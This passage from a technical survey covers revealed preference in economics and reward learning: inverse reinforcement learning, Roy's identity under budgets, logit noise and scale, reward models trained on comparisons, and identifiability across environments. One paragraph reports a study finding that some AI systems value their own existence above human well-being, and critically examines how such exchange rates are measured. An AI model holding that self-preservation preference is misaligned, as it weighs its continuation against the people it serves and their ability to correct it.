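Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced another way to reach the same answer, which Rawat and Rust describe. It finds the policy with the highest entropy among those that match the observed feature counts. The reward weights are the multipliers on these constraints, as the marginal utility of income is the multiplier on the shopper's budget constraint. In the example, requiring slightly more time in B lowers the highest possible entropy at a rate of 1.54 per unit of discounted time.

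Rawat and Rust also present the difference between observed and predicted feature counts as the gradient of the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions under the model. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that matching the counts and maximising the likelihood are equivalent only with unlimited data, or if each action always leads to the same next state, as in the two-state example. Otherwise, the feature counts in a limited sample depend partly on chance transitions, which are unrelated to the agent's preferences. The likelihood corrects for this, but its loss may no longer be convex, so a search can stop at a point that isn't the best fit.

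Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and three standard methods economists use to estimate dynamic discrete choice models share a common form of objective, policy and gradient, but differ in how they approximate the value function. Oğuz and Bray use the envelope theorem to differentiate the value in such models while holding the policy fixed. Even with this simplification, the traditional method has to solve a new system of equations for every parameter at each step, which is very slow if the reward is a neural network. Their estimator solves the necessary equations in advance, which cuts the time between network updates from hours to seconds.

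### An agent with a spending limit

None of these results for sequential choice involves a budget, but we can give the agent one to get a quotient like Roy's. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) already uses Lagrange multipliers to relate an agent's optimal reward to its cost budgets. But the quotient doesn't seem to appear in the literature, so the rest of this section derives it.

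Suppose that actions use up resources, such as fuel, with prices p₁, p₂ and so on. Let Xᵢ be the expected discounted amount of resource i that a policy uses. This is a sum of occupancies multiplied by the amount each action uses. The agent maximises its expected discounted reward subject to the limit Σ pᵢXᵢ ≤ m. With a multiplier μ on the limit, the Lagrangian is

L = Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) + μ(m − Σ pᵢXᵢ)

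By the envelope theorem, we can hold the policy and μ fixed and differentiate. If the best value V is differentiable, this gives ∂V/∂m = μ and ∂V/∂pᵢ = −μXᵢ. If μ is positive,

Xᵢ = −(∂V/∂pᵢ) / (∂V/∂m)

This has the same form as Roy's identity, with the expected use of a resource in place of a purchase.

For example, a driver can take one of two routes. Route A pays 10 and uses 4 units of fuel. Route B pays 6 and uses 1 unit of fuel and 1 toll. Both prices are $1, so A costs $4 and B costs $2. The driver may spend at most $3 per trip on average. The best policy is to take each route half the time, for an average reward of 8. In general, if A costs more than B and the limit lies between the two costs, the driver takes A with probability

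(m − p_fuel − p_toll) / (3p_fuel − p_toll)

and V is 6 plus 4 times this probability. Differentiating V at the original prices and budget gives:

| Change in | Derivative of V | Derivative with doubled rewards | Expected use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 2 | 4 | |
| Fuel price | −5 | −10 | 2.5 |
| Toll price | −1 | −2 | 0.5 |

Dividing the fuel derivative by the budget derivative and changing the sign gives 2.5 units of fuel, which is the average per trip, since half the trips use 4 units and half use 1. The same calculation with the toll derivative gives 0.5, and the driver does pay a toll on half the trips. Doubling the rewards doubles all three derivatives, so the quotients stay the same. Adding 3 to both rewards changes none of the derivatives.

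As with the shopper, squaring V leaves the quotients unchanged, but squaring the individual rewards may change them. Suppose the driver can also stay at home, which earns no reward and costs nothing. With the original rewards, the best policy is still to split trips equally between A and B. With the squared rewards of 100, 36 and 0, that policy earns 68 on average, but taking A three times out of four and otherwise staying at home costs the same and earns 75. The driver switches to this policy, and the quotients become 3 units of fuel and no tolls.

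Roy's identity also works for sequential choice. Suppose the manager in the engine example has to buy each replacement engine for $1, and expected discounted spending can be at most $0.20. Without that limit, the best policy would spend $0.40. With it, the best value is 15.33, halfway between the value of replacing worn engines and the value of never replacing them. This best value rises at a rate of 3.33 per dollar of budget and falls at a rate of 0.67 per dollar of price. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 0.2, the expected discounted number of replacements.

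A budget can also cause a kink when there is no tie. If the driver can stay at home and has a budget of exactly $2, the only best policy is always to take B. Each extra dollar raises the value by 2, because the driver would sometimes take A, but each dollar taken away lowers it by 3, because the driver would sometimes stay at home. The ordinary derivatives therefore don't exist here. But a rise in the fuel price also lowers the value by 3 per dollar, and a fall raises it by 2. Dividing the effect of a price rise by that of a budget cut, or the effect of a price fall by that of a budget increase, gives 1 unit of fuel, the correct amount.

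The quotient is undefined if the limit doesn't bind. With an average of $5 to spend, the driver always takes A and has $1 left over. Small changes in the budget or in either price don't change the value, so the quotient is 0/0, as it is for the shopper who already has everything they want. The same happens if the $3 limit applies to each trip separately, because the driver can then afford only B and has $1 left each time. In both cases, the derivatives with respect to the rewards still show which route the driver takes.

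## Do noisy choices reveal how strong a preference is?

Noisy choices seem to contain information about how strong a preference is, which the choices of an agent who always takes the best option don't contain. If a traveller takes the fast train 99 percent of the time, the difference between the trains presumably matters more to them than if they take it 51 percent of the time, although the higher percentage can also mean that their choices contain less noise.

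### The size of a reward and the size of the noise

In the logit model, someone who chooses between two options with utilities u₁ and u₂ takes the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp( −(u₁ − u₂) / λ ))

where λ is the noise scale. As with the noisy agent's rewards, only the ratio to λ matters. A difference of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives 73 percent, and so does a difference of 100 with a noise scale of 100. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually write the same formula with a rationality coefficient, 1/λ, that multiplies the reward, and no number of choices can separate the two factors. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically produces the same record as someone who cares little but chooses carefully.

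Suppose the fast train saves an hour and costs $10 more than the slow one. An analyst fits a logit model to one traveller's trips, with the noise scale set to 1, and finds coefficients of −0.2 per dollar and −0.05 per minute. The extra cost lowers the fast train's utility by 2 and the time saved raises it by 3, for a net difference of 1, so this traveller takes the fast train on 73 percent of trips. A second traveller has coefficients of −0.4 and −0.1, which double the difference to 2 and give a share of 88 percent.

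Dividing the time coefficient by the price coefficient gives 25 cents a minute, or $15 an hour, for both travellers, so each would be indifferent between the trains if the fast one cost $15 more. The second traveller's doubled coefficients could mean that this traveller cares twice as much about both money and time, but they fit equally well with someone who cares exactly as much as the first traveller and whose choices are half as noisy.

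The analyst can fix the unit of utility by setting the noise scale to 1, or by dividing everything by the price coefficient so that the unit is a dollar:

| | First traveller | Second traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of a dollar, if the noise scale is 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Utility of an hour saved, if the noise scale is 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Value of an hour saved, in dollars | $15 | $15 |
| Noise scale, in dollars | $5 | $2.50 |
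| Share of trips by fast train | 73% | 88% |

The price coefficient, without its minus sign, is the marginal utility of income, so measuring in dollars means dividing by it, as Roy's identity does. This also makes the travellers' noise comparable, but only in dollars. If the second traveller is poorer and a dollar matters twice as much to them, their noise in utils could be just as large as the first traveller's.

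Batley (2007), in *On ordinal utility, cardinal utility, and random utility*, points out that a valuation such as $15 an hour doesn't depend on the scale of utility, for the same reason that the quotient in Roy's identity doesn't.

The mixing of scale and noise causes trouble when analysts combine data. Transport researchers often have records of real trips and answers to hypothetical questions, and the answers contain less noise. The usual remedy, according to Batley, is to take the scale of one data set as the base and estimate the other's relative to it. The base scale itself remains arbitrary. If the first traveller's answers gave coefficients of −0.4 and −0.1, double those from the trips, the analyst would treat the answers as half as noisy. Analysts can test this explanation, because a change in noise alters all coefficients in the same proportion. If only the price coefficient had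 doubled, the value of an hour would have fallen to $7.50, and less noise couldn't account for that.

### An ordinal theory with a cardinal model

Demand reveals only an ordinal utility function, yet analysts of noisy choice worry about scale. Batley explains this by distinguishing the theory of random utility from the model that most analysts use.

Jacob Marschak and H. D. Block set out the theory in 1960. They considered one person who faces the same options repeatedly and whose ranking of them varies between occasions. In Batley's example, someone chooses among three options five times. The first option always has a utility of 2 and the second always has 3, while the third has 4 on two occasions and 1 on the other three. The person therefore chooses the third option twice and the second three times. The theory is ordinal, meaning that choices depend only on how the options rank on each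 occasion. Squaring every utility preserves those rankings, so the choices and their frequencies stay the same.

The usual model adds the assumption that each option's utility is a fixed part plus noise whose distribution doesn't depend on the fixed part. Marschak and colleagues connected this form with random utility theory in 1963, drawing on Gustav Fechner's nineteenth-century work on how people judge which of two physical stimuli is stronger. Under this assumption, squaring the fixed parts changes behaviour. If they are 1 and 2 and the noise scale is 1, the person takes the better option 73 percent of the time, and squaring them to 1 and 4 raises this to 95 percent. The only transformations that leave all the probabilities unchanged are adding the same constant to every utility and multiplying every utility, including its noise, by the same positive number. This makes the model cardinal,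 although random utility theory in general is not.

Batley accepts the cardinal model as a working tool, provided that analysts draw only conclusions that the ordinal theory supports. The value of time meets this condition. Batley argues that the log sum, a standard measure of the harm from a price rise, does not. Like one of McFadden's measures, it divides a fall in utility (here, expected maximum utility) by the marginal utility of income, so an increasing transformation of utility can change the result. Suppose a higher fare lowers the utility of someone's best option from 10 to 9.5, and a dollar is worth 0.5 units of utility. The loss is $1. If utility is squared, it falls from 100 to 90.25, and dividing by the same 0.5 gives $19.50.

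However, a dollar of compensation would still bring utility back to 10, or to 100 after squaring. The right amount depends only on the point at which the person is indifferent, so squaring makes the formula wrong but doesn't change the correct answer of $1. Batley's concern about forecasts is harder to answer. To predict choices at a fare nobody has paid, the analyst extrapolates from the fitted utility differences and the assumed noise, neither of which comes from the ordinal theory.

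### Do choice frequencies measure intensity?

Some researchers have treated the cardinal model as a way to measure preferences rather than just a convenience. *Time will tell* (2018) traces models in which the noise has the same shape for every pair of options to a result by Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. Results of this type give conditions under which a utility function u exists such that someone chooses w over x at least as often as y over z exactly when

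u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z)

An observer can test this. Rearranging the inequality gives u(w) − u(y) ≥ u(x) − u(z), so the person must also choose w over y at least as often as they choose x over z.

The assumption of equal noise also lets an observer predict choices between pairs they have never seen. If someone chooses A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time, the logit model predicts that they will choose A over C 88 percent of the time. *Time will tell* shows that if the noise has the same shape for every pair, an observer can work out which of two options someone prefers from how often each is chosen over a third, even without assuming what that shape is.

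Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, examine the work of the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wanted to derive cardinal utility from choices. They deny that choice frequencies show how much more someone prefers one option to another. The theorems that derive utilities from these frequencies assume conditions on probabilities, not on strength of preference, so they see no reason to think the resulting utility differences represent it. They make the same objection to utilities derived from gambles, which they interpret as describing attitudes to risk. They also note that theorists developed models of random choice for people who make mistakes or have no settled ranking, and they argue that it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ordering of preference differences.

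A concrete example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If leaning slightly towards something means choosing it 55 percent of the time, the logit model predicts that he will choose the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60 percent of the time.

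A natural explanation is that the boy's uncertainty about owning a pony doesn't affect his choice between two bicycles. That comparison has little noise, so even a small difference in utility leads him to choose the same bicycle nearly 100 percent of the time. A choice frequency measures a utility difference relative to the noise in that comparison. It can show which of two preferences is stronger only if the noise is equally large in both. Equal noise is more plausible for trains that differ only in price and duration than for ponies and bicycles.

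Even if the noise is equal, the spacing of the utilities depends on how the analyst writes the logit model. The analyst can also give each option a positive score, exp(utility/λ), and make the probability of choosing an option its share of the total score. With λ = 1, utilities of 0, 1 and 2 become scores of 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Both versions predict the same choices, but the steps between options are equal in utilities, while in scores they are 1.7 and 4.7. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function relatively cardinal if only its zero point and unit remain arbitrary once the form of the model is fixed. They use the same exponential transformation to show that even direct comparisons of preference differences can't establish more than relative cardinality.

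They are more optimistic about choices between exchanges. In an example from Suppes and Muriel Winet, a housewife owns a toaster and a floor waxer. She can trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice directly compares the two changes, so it is evidence of which she wants more. Suppes and Winet also suggested asking how much someone would pay for each exchange. This method requires people to rank amounts of money the same way whatever goods they own, which Baccelli and Mongin regard as a substantial assumption. In 1965, Luce and Suppes knew of no experiments that had tried either method.

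### Win rates and reward models

A reward model is usually a logit model, called the Bradley–Terry model in this setting, in which the two utilities are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The noise scale is 1 by convention, so a win rate of 73 percent means a reward difference of 1, 90 percent means 2.2, and 99 percent means 4.6.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons identify only differences in reward. Developers therefore have to add a normalisation or use the scores only to compare answers. Since annotators compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to the score of every poem written for one prompt changes none of the choice probabilities. A poem that scores 3 is therefore not necessarily a better answer than a medical diagnosis that scores 1. Adding a separate constant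 for each prompt is the one-step version of potential shaping, with prompts as the starting states.

The unit causes more trouble than the zero point. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements that almost every annotator would favour: correcting an obvious spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. If each improved answer wins 90 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives both improvements a value of 2.2. But the spelling correction might be worth 2 cents to the developer and the medical correction $200. Both would still win 90 percent of the time if the noise scale were 0.9 cents for the first comparison and $91 for the second. The noise could easily be larger in the medical case, for example because some annotators can't tell good advice from bad.

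Most data sets don't contain win rates, because annotators usually compare each pair of answers only once. A single comparison can't determine a reward difference, since increasing the difference always makes the observed choice more probable. The size of the fitted differences therefore depends on how the reward model generalises between similar answers and on any penalty for large scores.

Some developers ask annotators for more detail, such as whether an answer is slightly or significantly better. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to assign numbers to these grades by hand. Llama 2's developers tried requiring reward margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Another method treats four such grades as win rates of 95, 85, 75 and 65 percent, which correspond to reward differences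 of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Neither set of numbers is based on evidence about what annotators mean by the words.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the thresholds between grades from the data. On new comparisons, their predictions were within one grade of the annotator's grade about 85 percent of the time. They also prove that the fitted rewards and thresholds can grow without limit if some solution puts every training example in the right grade and there is no penalty for large values. So the overall scale again depends partly on a choice by the developer.

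### Asking people what they would pay

Training a model to improve some answers may make others worse. In one training run with ordinary comparisons, Whitfill and Slocum found that the loss rose on 27 percent of the test prompts even though the overall loss fell. To judge these trade-offs, a developer needs to know how improvements on different prompts compare. In one of their illustrations, model A corrects a critical medical error, worth 100, while model B gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. Model A is much better overall, even though model B wins on two of the three prompts.

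Their main theorem is that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The proof uses two developers who agree on which answer is better for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, and so prefer different models. They supply identical data, so the algorithm must choose the same model for both and will be wrong for one of them.

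Whitfill and Slocum conclude that alignment needs cardinal feedback, but their proof supports a narrower claim. The two developers in the proof also agree about every gamble between answers to the same prompt, so a separate cardinal utility function for each prompt would not solve the problem either. The missing information is how prompts compare with one another. A choice between two whole models provides some of this information, even though it is ordinal. They prove that a complete ranking of models determines the reward up to one common unit and a zero point for each prompt.

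The following table combines that result with what follows from the formula for win rates. It assumes unlimited data of each kind.

| Data | What remains open in the reward |
|---|---|
| Noise-free choices between answers to the same prompt | Any increasing transformation, separately for each prompt |
| Win rates, if logit noise has the same scale for every prompt | A zero point for each prompt and one unit |
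| Win rates, if the noise scale can differ between prompts | A zero point and a unit for each prompt |
| A ranking of all possible models | A zero point for each prompt and one unit |
| Willingness to pay, if utility is linear in money | A zero point for each prompt |

A labeller might need weeks to decide which of two full-scale models they prefer. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five labellers. The labellers reported that stating an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than only choosing an answer.

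If utility is linear in money, willingness to pay is the difference in reward divided by the marginal utility of income. That makes $5 worth exactly five times as much as $1, which is reasonable for small sums. But no money changed hands, and people may state amounts that they wouldn't pay. Exaggerating more for medical advice than for spelling would distort the comparison between them, though exaggerating every amount by the same factor would only change the unit.

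Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to make labellers comparable. This removes differences due to wealth, but would also remove differences in how much two labellers care. The theorem is about the developer's preferences, but the amounts come from labellers, who may weigh prompts differently.

They offer two pieces of evidence that the amounts contain information that win rates don't. First, the amounts are more concentrated around their centre, with thinner tails, than the logistic distribution they take the Bradley–Terry model to imply. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise around the reward difference for a given pair and doesn't restrict how those differences vary across a data set. Second, a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a mean squared error 56 percent lower than that of a model trained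 on choices alone. Part of this gap may come from units, since rewards fitted to choices are in units of noise.

The training experiments are more informative. They compare direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without a separate reward model, with a version that fits the stated amounts. In the first experiment, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could compare whole models and the researchers could check which method favoured the model the labellers preferred. In another, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real judgements.

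| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the model the labeller prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the two methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
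| Gives the preferred answer where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Beats GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The first two rows are the most direct test, because they compare each method's selection with labellers' choice between whole models. In the larger experiment, the method that used amounts gave the preferred answer about as often as ordinary DPO, but did better on the prompts that mattered more and worse on style. The row weighted by willingness to pay favours the method trained on that measure, but the gain is similar with Claude's importance ratings.

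Another experiment simulated preferences with an existing reward model. Training on reward differences gave a mean reward 50 percent higher than training on choices. It also did better after 2,000 steps than training on choices did after more than 14,000. However, the simulated differences were exact, unlike the amounts people state.

### Ranking preferences by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses data that developers may already have, such as response times, as evidence of how strong a preference is. People often decide faster when their preference is strong, but some annotators are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, and uses only their order.

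Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from strongest to weakest preference, then fits a reward that makes this ranking probable, so stronger preferences tend to have larger reward differences. It also places a dummy item with a fixed difference of zero at the bottom of every ranking, which encourages the reward to be higher for each preferred answer than for the rejected one. If a group contains only one comparison, the method becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. These rankings compare differences directly, like the housewife's choice between exchanges. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Suppes and Winet for the result that, under reasonable assumptions, such rankings determine utility up to its unit and zero point.

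In simulations with known utilities and response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 percent of the data. The researchers then used it to train reward models on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI answers, with four judgements of each pair. They tested these models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark of how well reward models pick the better answer.

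The results depended heavily on which signal of preference strength was used. Ranking by how many of the four annotators agreed raised the benchmark score by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised the score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response time performed poorly. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because annotators also had to rate and justify their choices, which obscured how long the decision itself took.

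Agreement among annotators, the most successful signal, is itself a choice frequency. If all four annotators notice a spelling mistake, the preference for correcting it counts as strong. The gain on the benchmark shows that agreement helps a reward model predict which answer is better, but not that the fitted differences in utility measure how much better it is. Real data sets contain no true utilities to check those differences against, so Kaufmann and colleagues could test this only where they knew the utilities, by correlating the sizes of the true and fitted differences.

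### Exchange rates from language models' choices

The same methods can describe the choices of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500. Their examples include receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The prompt told the models to answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders.

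They then fitted a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each outcome o follows a normal distribution with its own mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o). The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every probability unchanged, so the unit is still arbitrary. But the noise no longer has to be the same for every comparison, and the model can therefore fit Savage's example. Give the ordinary bicycle, the pony and the better bicycle means of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and standard deviations of 0.1, 2 and 0.1. The boy then makes the two difficult choices 55 percent of the time in the expected direction, and nearly always takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one.

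Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, under 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. This is good evidence that the answers follow a ranking, but it doesn't show how far apart the utilities are, because a ranking can be free of cycles with any spacing between them.

Mazeika and colleagues analyse exchange rates, among other values, and report cases of AI systems that value their own existence above human well-being. An exchange rate is the number of units of one thing that a model treats as equal to one unit of another. It can be derived from fitted utilities by finding amounts of the two things that have the same mean utility. Like the travellers' $15 an hour, the exchange rate depends only on where the model is indifferent, so neither the noise scale nor an increasing transformation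 of the means changes it. Saying that one outcome has ten times the utility of another would be meaningless, because the zero point is arbitrary.

Exchange rates can still mislead if they come from a fitted curve and the language model was never offered the trade. Suppose the mean utility of N units of good A is b ln N, and that of N units of good B is b ln N + 1. One unit of B is then worth e^(1/b) units of A, which is 7.4 if b is 0.5 and 55 if b is 0.25. With the same noise, the model chooses B over an equal amount of A equally often in both cases. The exchange rate is higher in the second case only because the amounts have less effect on the answers. A model whose answers barely depend on the amounts would get an extreme exchange rate. In the second case, offering the model a choice between 55 units of A and one unit of B would show whether it treats them as equal.

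An even split between two outcomes is also ambiguous. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time when the researchers combine both orders of presentation. The fitted utilities would be equal, as they would be for an indifferent model. The researchers could tell these models apart by looking at each order separately or by allowing "no preference" as an answer. Neither check would show whether a model acts on the preferences it states, because the outcomes are hypothetical and the answers don't affect which one occurs.

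## Can observing the agent in more environments pin the reward down?

Inverse reinforcement learning usually uses data from one agent in one environment, whereas demand records cover a shopper's choices under many budgets. Changing where actions lead, or how heavily the agent discounts the future, supplies the kind of variation that price changes supply for the shopper. If the noise scale is known, observing the agent in two suitable environments can determine every reward up to a constant added to all of them.

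### One more observation

The agent in the two-state example moves from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a noise scale of 1. Many reward functions that differ by potential shaping fit this behaviour. The table shows the probability of moving from A in other environments, as predicted by the three reward functions compared earlier and by the one that gives 1.54 for each period in B and nothing in A.

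| Environment | A and B equally valuable | B worth 10 more than A | Staying pays 0 | Only the state matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Discount factor of 0 | 80% | 0.05% | 99.9999% | 50% |
| Each action fails one time in ten | 80% | 40% | 98% | 75% |

With a discount factor of zero, the agent compares only immediate rewards. If A and B are equally valuable, the reward is −0.22 for moving from A and −1.61 for staying, so the agent still moves 80 percent of the time. If B is worth 10 more than A, the reward for moving is −9.22 and the agent almost never moves. One more observation distinguishes all four reward functions.

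Observing the same agent with a discount factor of zero rules out almost all the rewards that fit its choices in the original environment. Suppose it now moves from A half the time. The two actions then have the same immediate reward, so moving's advantage of log 4, or 1.39, in the original environment must come entirely from the value of the next state. Dividing by the original discount factor of 0.9 shows that B is worth 1.54 more than A. The observer still doesn't know the level of the two values, but changing both by the same amount only adds a constant to every reward. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should also stay in B half the time. If it doesn't, no reward fits both records.

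Observers can rarely change an agent's discount factor, but they can often change what its actions do. The predictions differ again in the last row of the table, where the agent sometimes stays where it is when it tries to move, and sometimes moves when it tries to stay.

The first column never changes because, when both states are equally valuable, the agent doesn't care where it ends up and behaves the same way in every environment. Cao and colleagues observed that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly choose this reward. It is a poor choice for predicting behaviour in new environments.

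### When two environments are enough

A reward fits the behaviour in one environment if it differs from the true reward by potential shaping, calculated with that environment's transition probabilities and discount factor. To fit the behaviour in two environments, the same change in reward must be potential shaping in both. There must then be functions w and w̃ of the state such that, for every state and action,

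w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

where the tildes mark the second environment. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this equation holds only when w or w̃ is constant. They prove that two noisy agents with the same reward, in environments of this kind, identify it up to a constant, unless no reward fits both agents. With n states and k actions there are n × k equations but only 2n unknowns, so most pairs of environments that differ enough should qualify.

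Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this definition into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place the matrix I − γTₐ for the first environment next to the corresponding matrix for the second, where Tₐ contains the transition probabilities under that action and I is the identity matrix. They then stack the results for all actions. With n states, the reward is identified up to a constant if and only if the combined matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that it contains 2n − 1 independent equations. In the two-state example, comparing discount factors of 0.9 and 0 gives four equations, of which three are independent, as required. With three environments, the required rank is 3n − 1. The condition held in all 100 pairs of environments they randomly generated with 18 states and five actions.

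Both results assume that the noise scale λ is known. If λ is unknown but the same in every environment, observing more environments can eliminate the unknown value of each state, but the reward's unit remains arbitrary.

Environments also have to differ enough to be useful in practice. If the second discount factor in the example is 0.89 instead of zero, the predicted probabilities of moving from A in the first two columns of the table are 80 and 78.3 percent. An observer would need to see a couple of thousand choices in A to tell these apart reliably. Rolland and colleagues point out that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also make the rank look sufficient when it isn't, and derive a safety margin for this.

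A less obvious assumption is that the reward depends only on the state and the action. Suppose instead that the agent receives the reward for moving from A only if it arrives in B, and that the other rewards also depend on where it ends up. Then all four reward functions predict 75 percent even when actions sometimes fail. Potential shaping of a reward that depends on the next state preserves behaviour under any transition probabilities, as Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 for agents without noise. Changing the transitions alone therefore can't remove the ambiguity among these rewards, but changing the discount factor still can.

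Observing an agent in two environments can reveal more about its reward than observing a shopper under every possible budget reveals about the shopper's utility, because only the agent adds up its rewards over time.

### One agent with a deadline

A single agent with a known deadline can supply several observations. At its last decision it has no future to consider, so it acts like an agent with a discount factor of zero. Its earlier decisions also reflect what the next state is worth. Cao and colleagues show when this is enough to identify the reward up to a constant, assuming that the reward doesn't change over time and that the observer knows any final reward. In the two-state example, two decisions are enough.

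Identification fails if the agent has too little control over which states it visits, and when. On a chessboard where the agent must move to a neighbouring square at each step, it always alternates between black and white squares. Adding 5 to the reward on every white square therefore changes the total reward of every possible path by the same amount. Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning True Objectives*, give a test for identification when the agent has a deadline. A computer can run the test efficiently even if the deadline is distant. A five-by-five grid with a 15-step deadline passed, but it failed once they removed the option to stay in the same square, which makes the grid like this chessboard.

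### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments needs only a few to pin down the reward. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an agent without noise whose reward depends only on the state. The observer can choose any transition probabilities and sees the agent's whole policy in each environment.

The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in either state of a pair or switch to the other. The agent's choice shows which has the higher reward. The experimenter then pairs up the preferred states and repeats the process until only the best state remains. A similar process finds the worst. The experimenter then makes both of these states impossible to leave. In every other state, the agent chooses between staying and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability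 and to the worst otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when the probability of the best state is 30 percent, the state's reward lies 30 percent of the way from worst to best. The experimenter finds this probability for all states at once by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for measuring utility, with environments in place of lotteries. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the required precision. For 100 states and a precision of one percent, about 20 experiments are enough.

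The experiments leave the reward's scale and an added constant undetermined, and they can't rule out a reward that is the same everywhere. Amin and Singh regard the choice of scale and constant as a matter of representation, because two rewards that differ only in this way lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Cao and colleagues can also fix the scale, but only because they assume a known amount of noise, which serves as a unit of measurement.

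Few experimenters can choose transition probabilities freely. Amin and Singh also consider one who can only build walls in a maze. An agent that always takes the shortest path to square x might care about nothing else, or it might also value square y a little. Suppose the experimenter adds walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only four. If the agent then goes to y, y has a reward too, and the distances show roughly how the two rewards compare. Amin and Singh's algorithm picks each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. It needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. In simulated mazes with 100 squares and rewards of 0, 1 or 10, even the best single-maze method they tried was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

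### Predicting behaviour without identifying the reward

Some rewards can't be identified no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose changes the agent can't influence. Paying a farmer an extra 5 on every rainy day, whatever they do, wouldn't change their behaviour in any of these environments, so watching them couldn't reveal the payment.

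For the same reason, not knowing about the payment doesn't matter if the aim is to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards fitted to two environments always give correct predictions in a third if and only if observing the agent there wouldn't narrow the set of possible rewards any further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. Observing four experts who had faced different winds wasn't enough to identify the reward. The reward fitted to their behaviour still gave the best policy for a wind pattern none of them had faced, and observing more experts added nothing.

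In another test, a firm decided how much to invest while its productivity varied at random. Observing the firm in two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The fitted reward still predicted the firm's behaviour correctly when productivity shocks were 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the two environments.

### Assuming the reward of one action

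With only one environment, economists usually assume part of the answer. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove that only one set of utilities fits the data once the analyst fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random shocks, and the present and future utility of one reference action, which Kang calls the anchor action. In a problem without a deadline, the analyst only needs to fix the anchor action's current reward in each state, because the values of the states follow from that.

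To see how, let staying be the anchor action, with a reward of zero. The value of a state always equals the value of taking an action there minus the logarithm of that action's probability. For staying in A, this gives

V(A) = 0.9V(A) − log 0.2

so V(A) is 16.09. The same calculation for B gives 2.23, and the rewards for moving follow from these values.

Magnac and Thesmar also prove that any other choice of the fixed quantities, including the discount factor, fits the same data equally well, so we can't tell from the data whether a choice is wrong. The original behaviour in the example fits an agent with a discount factor of zero if its rewards are the logarithms of the observed probabilities.

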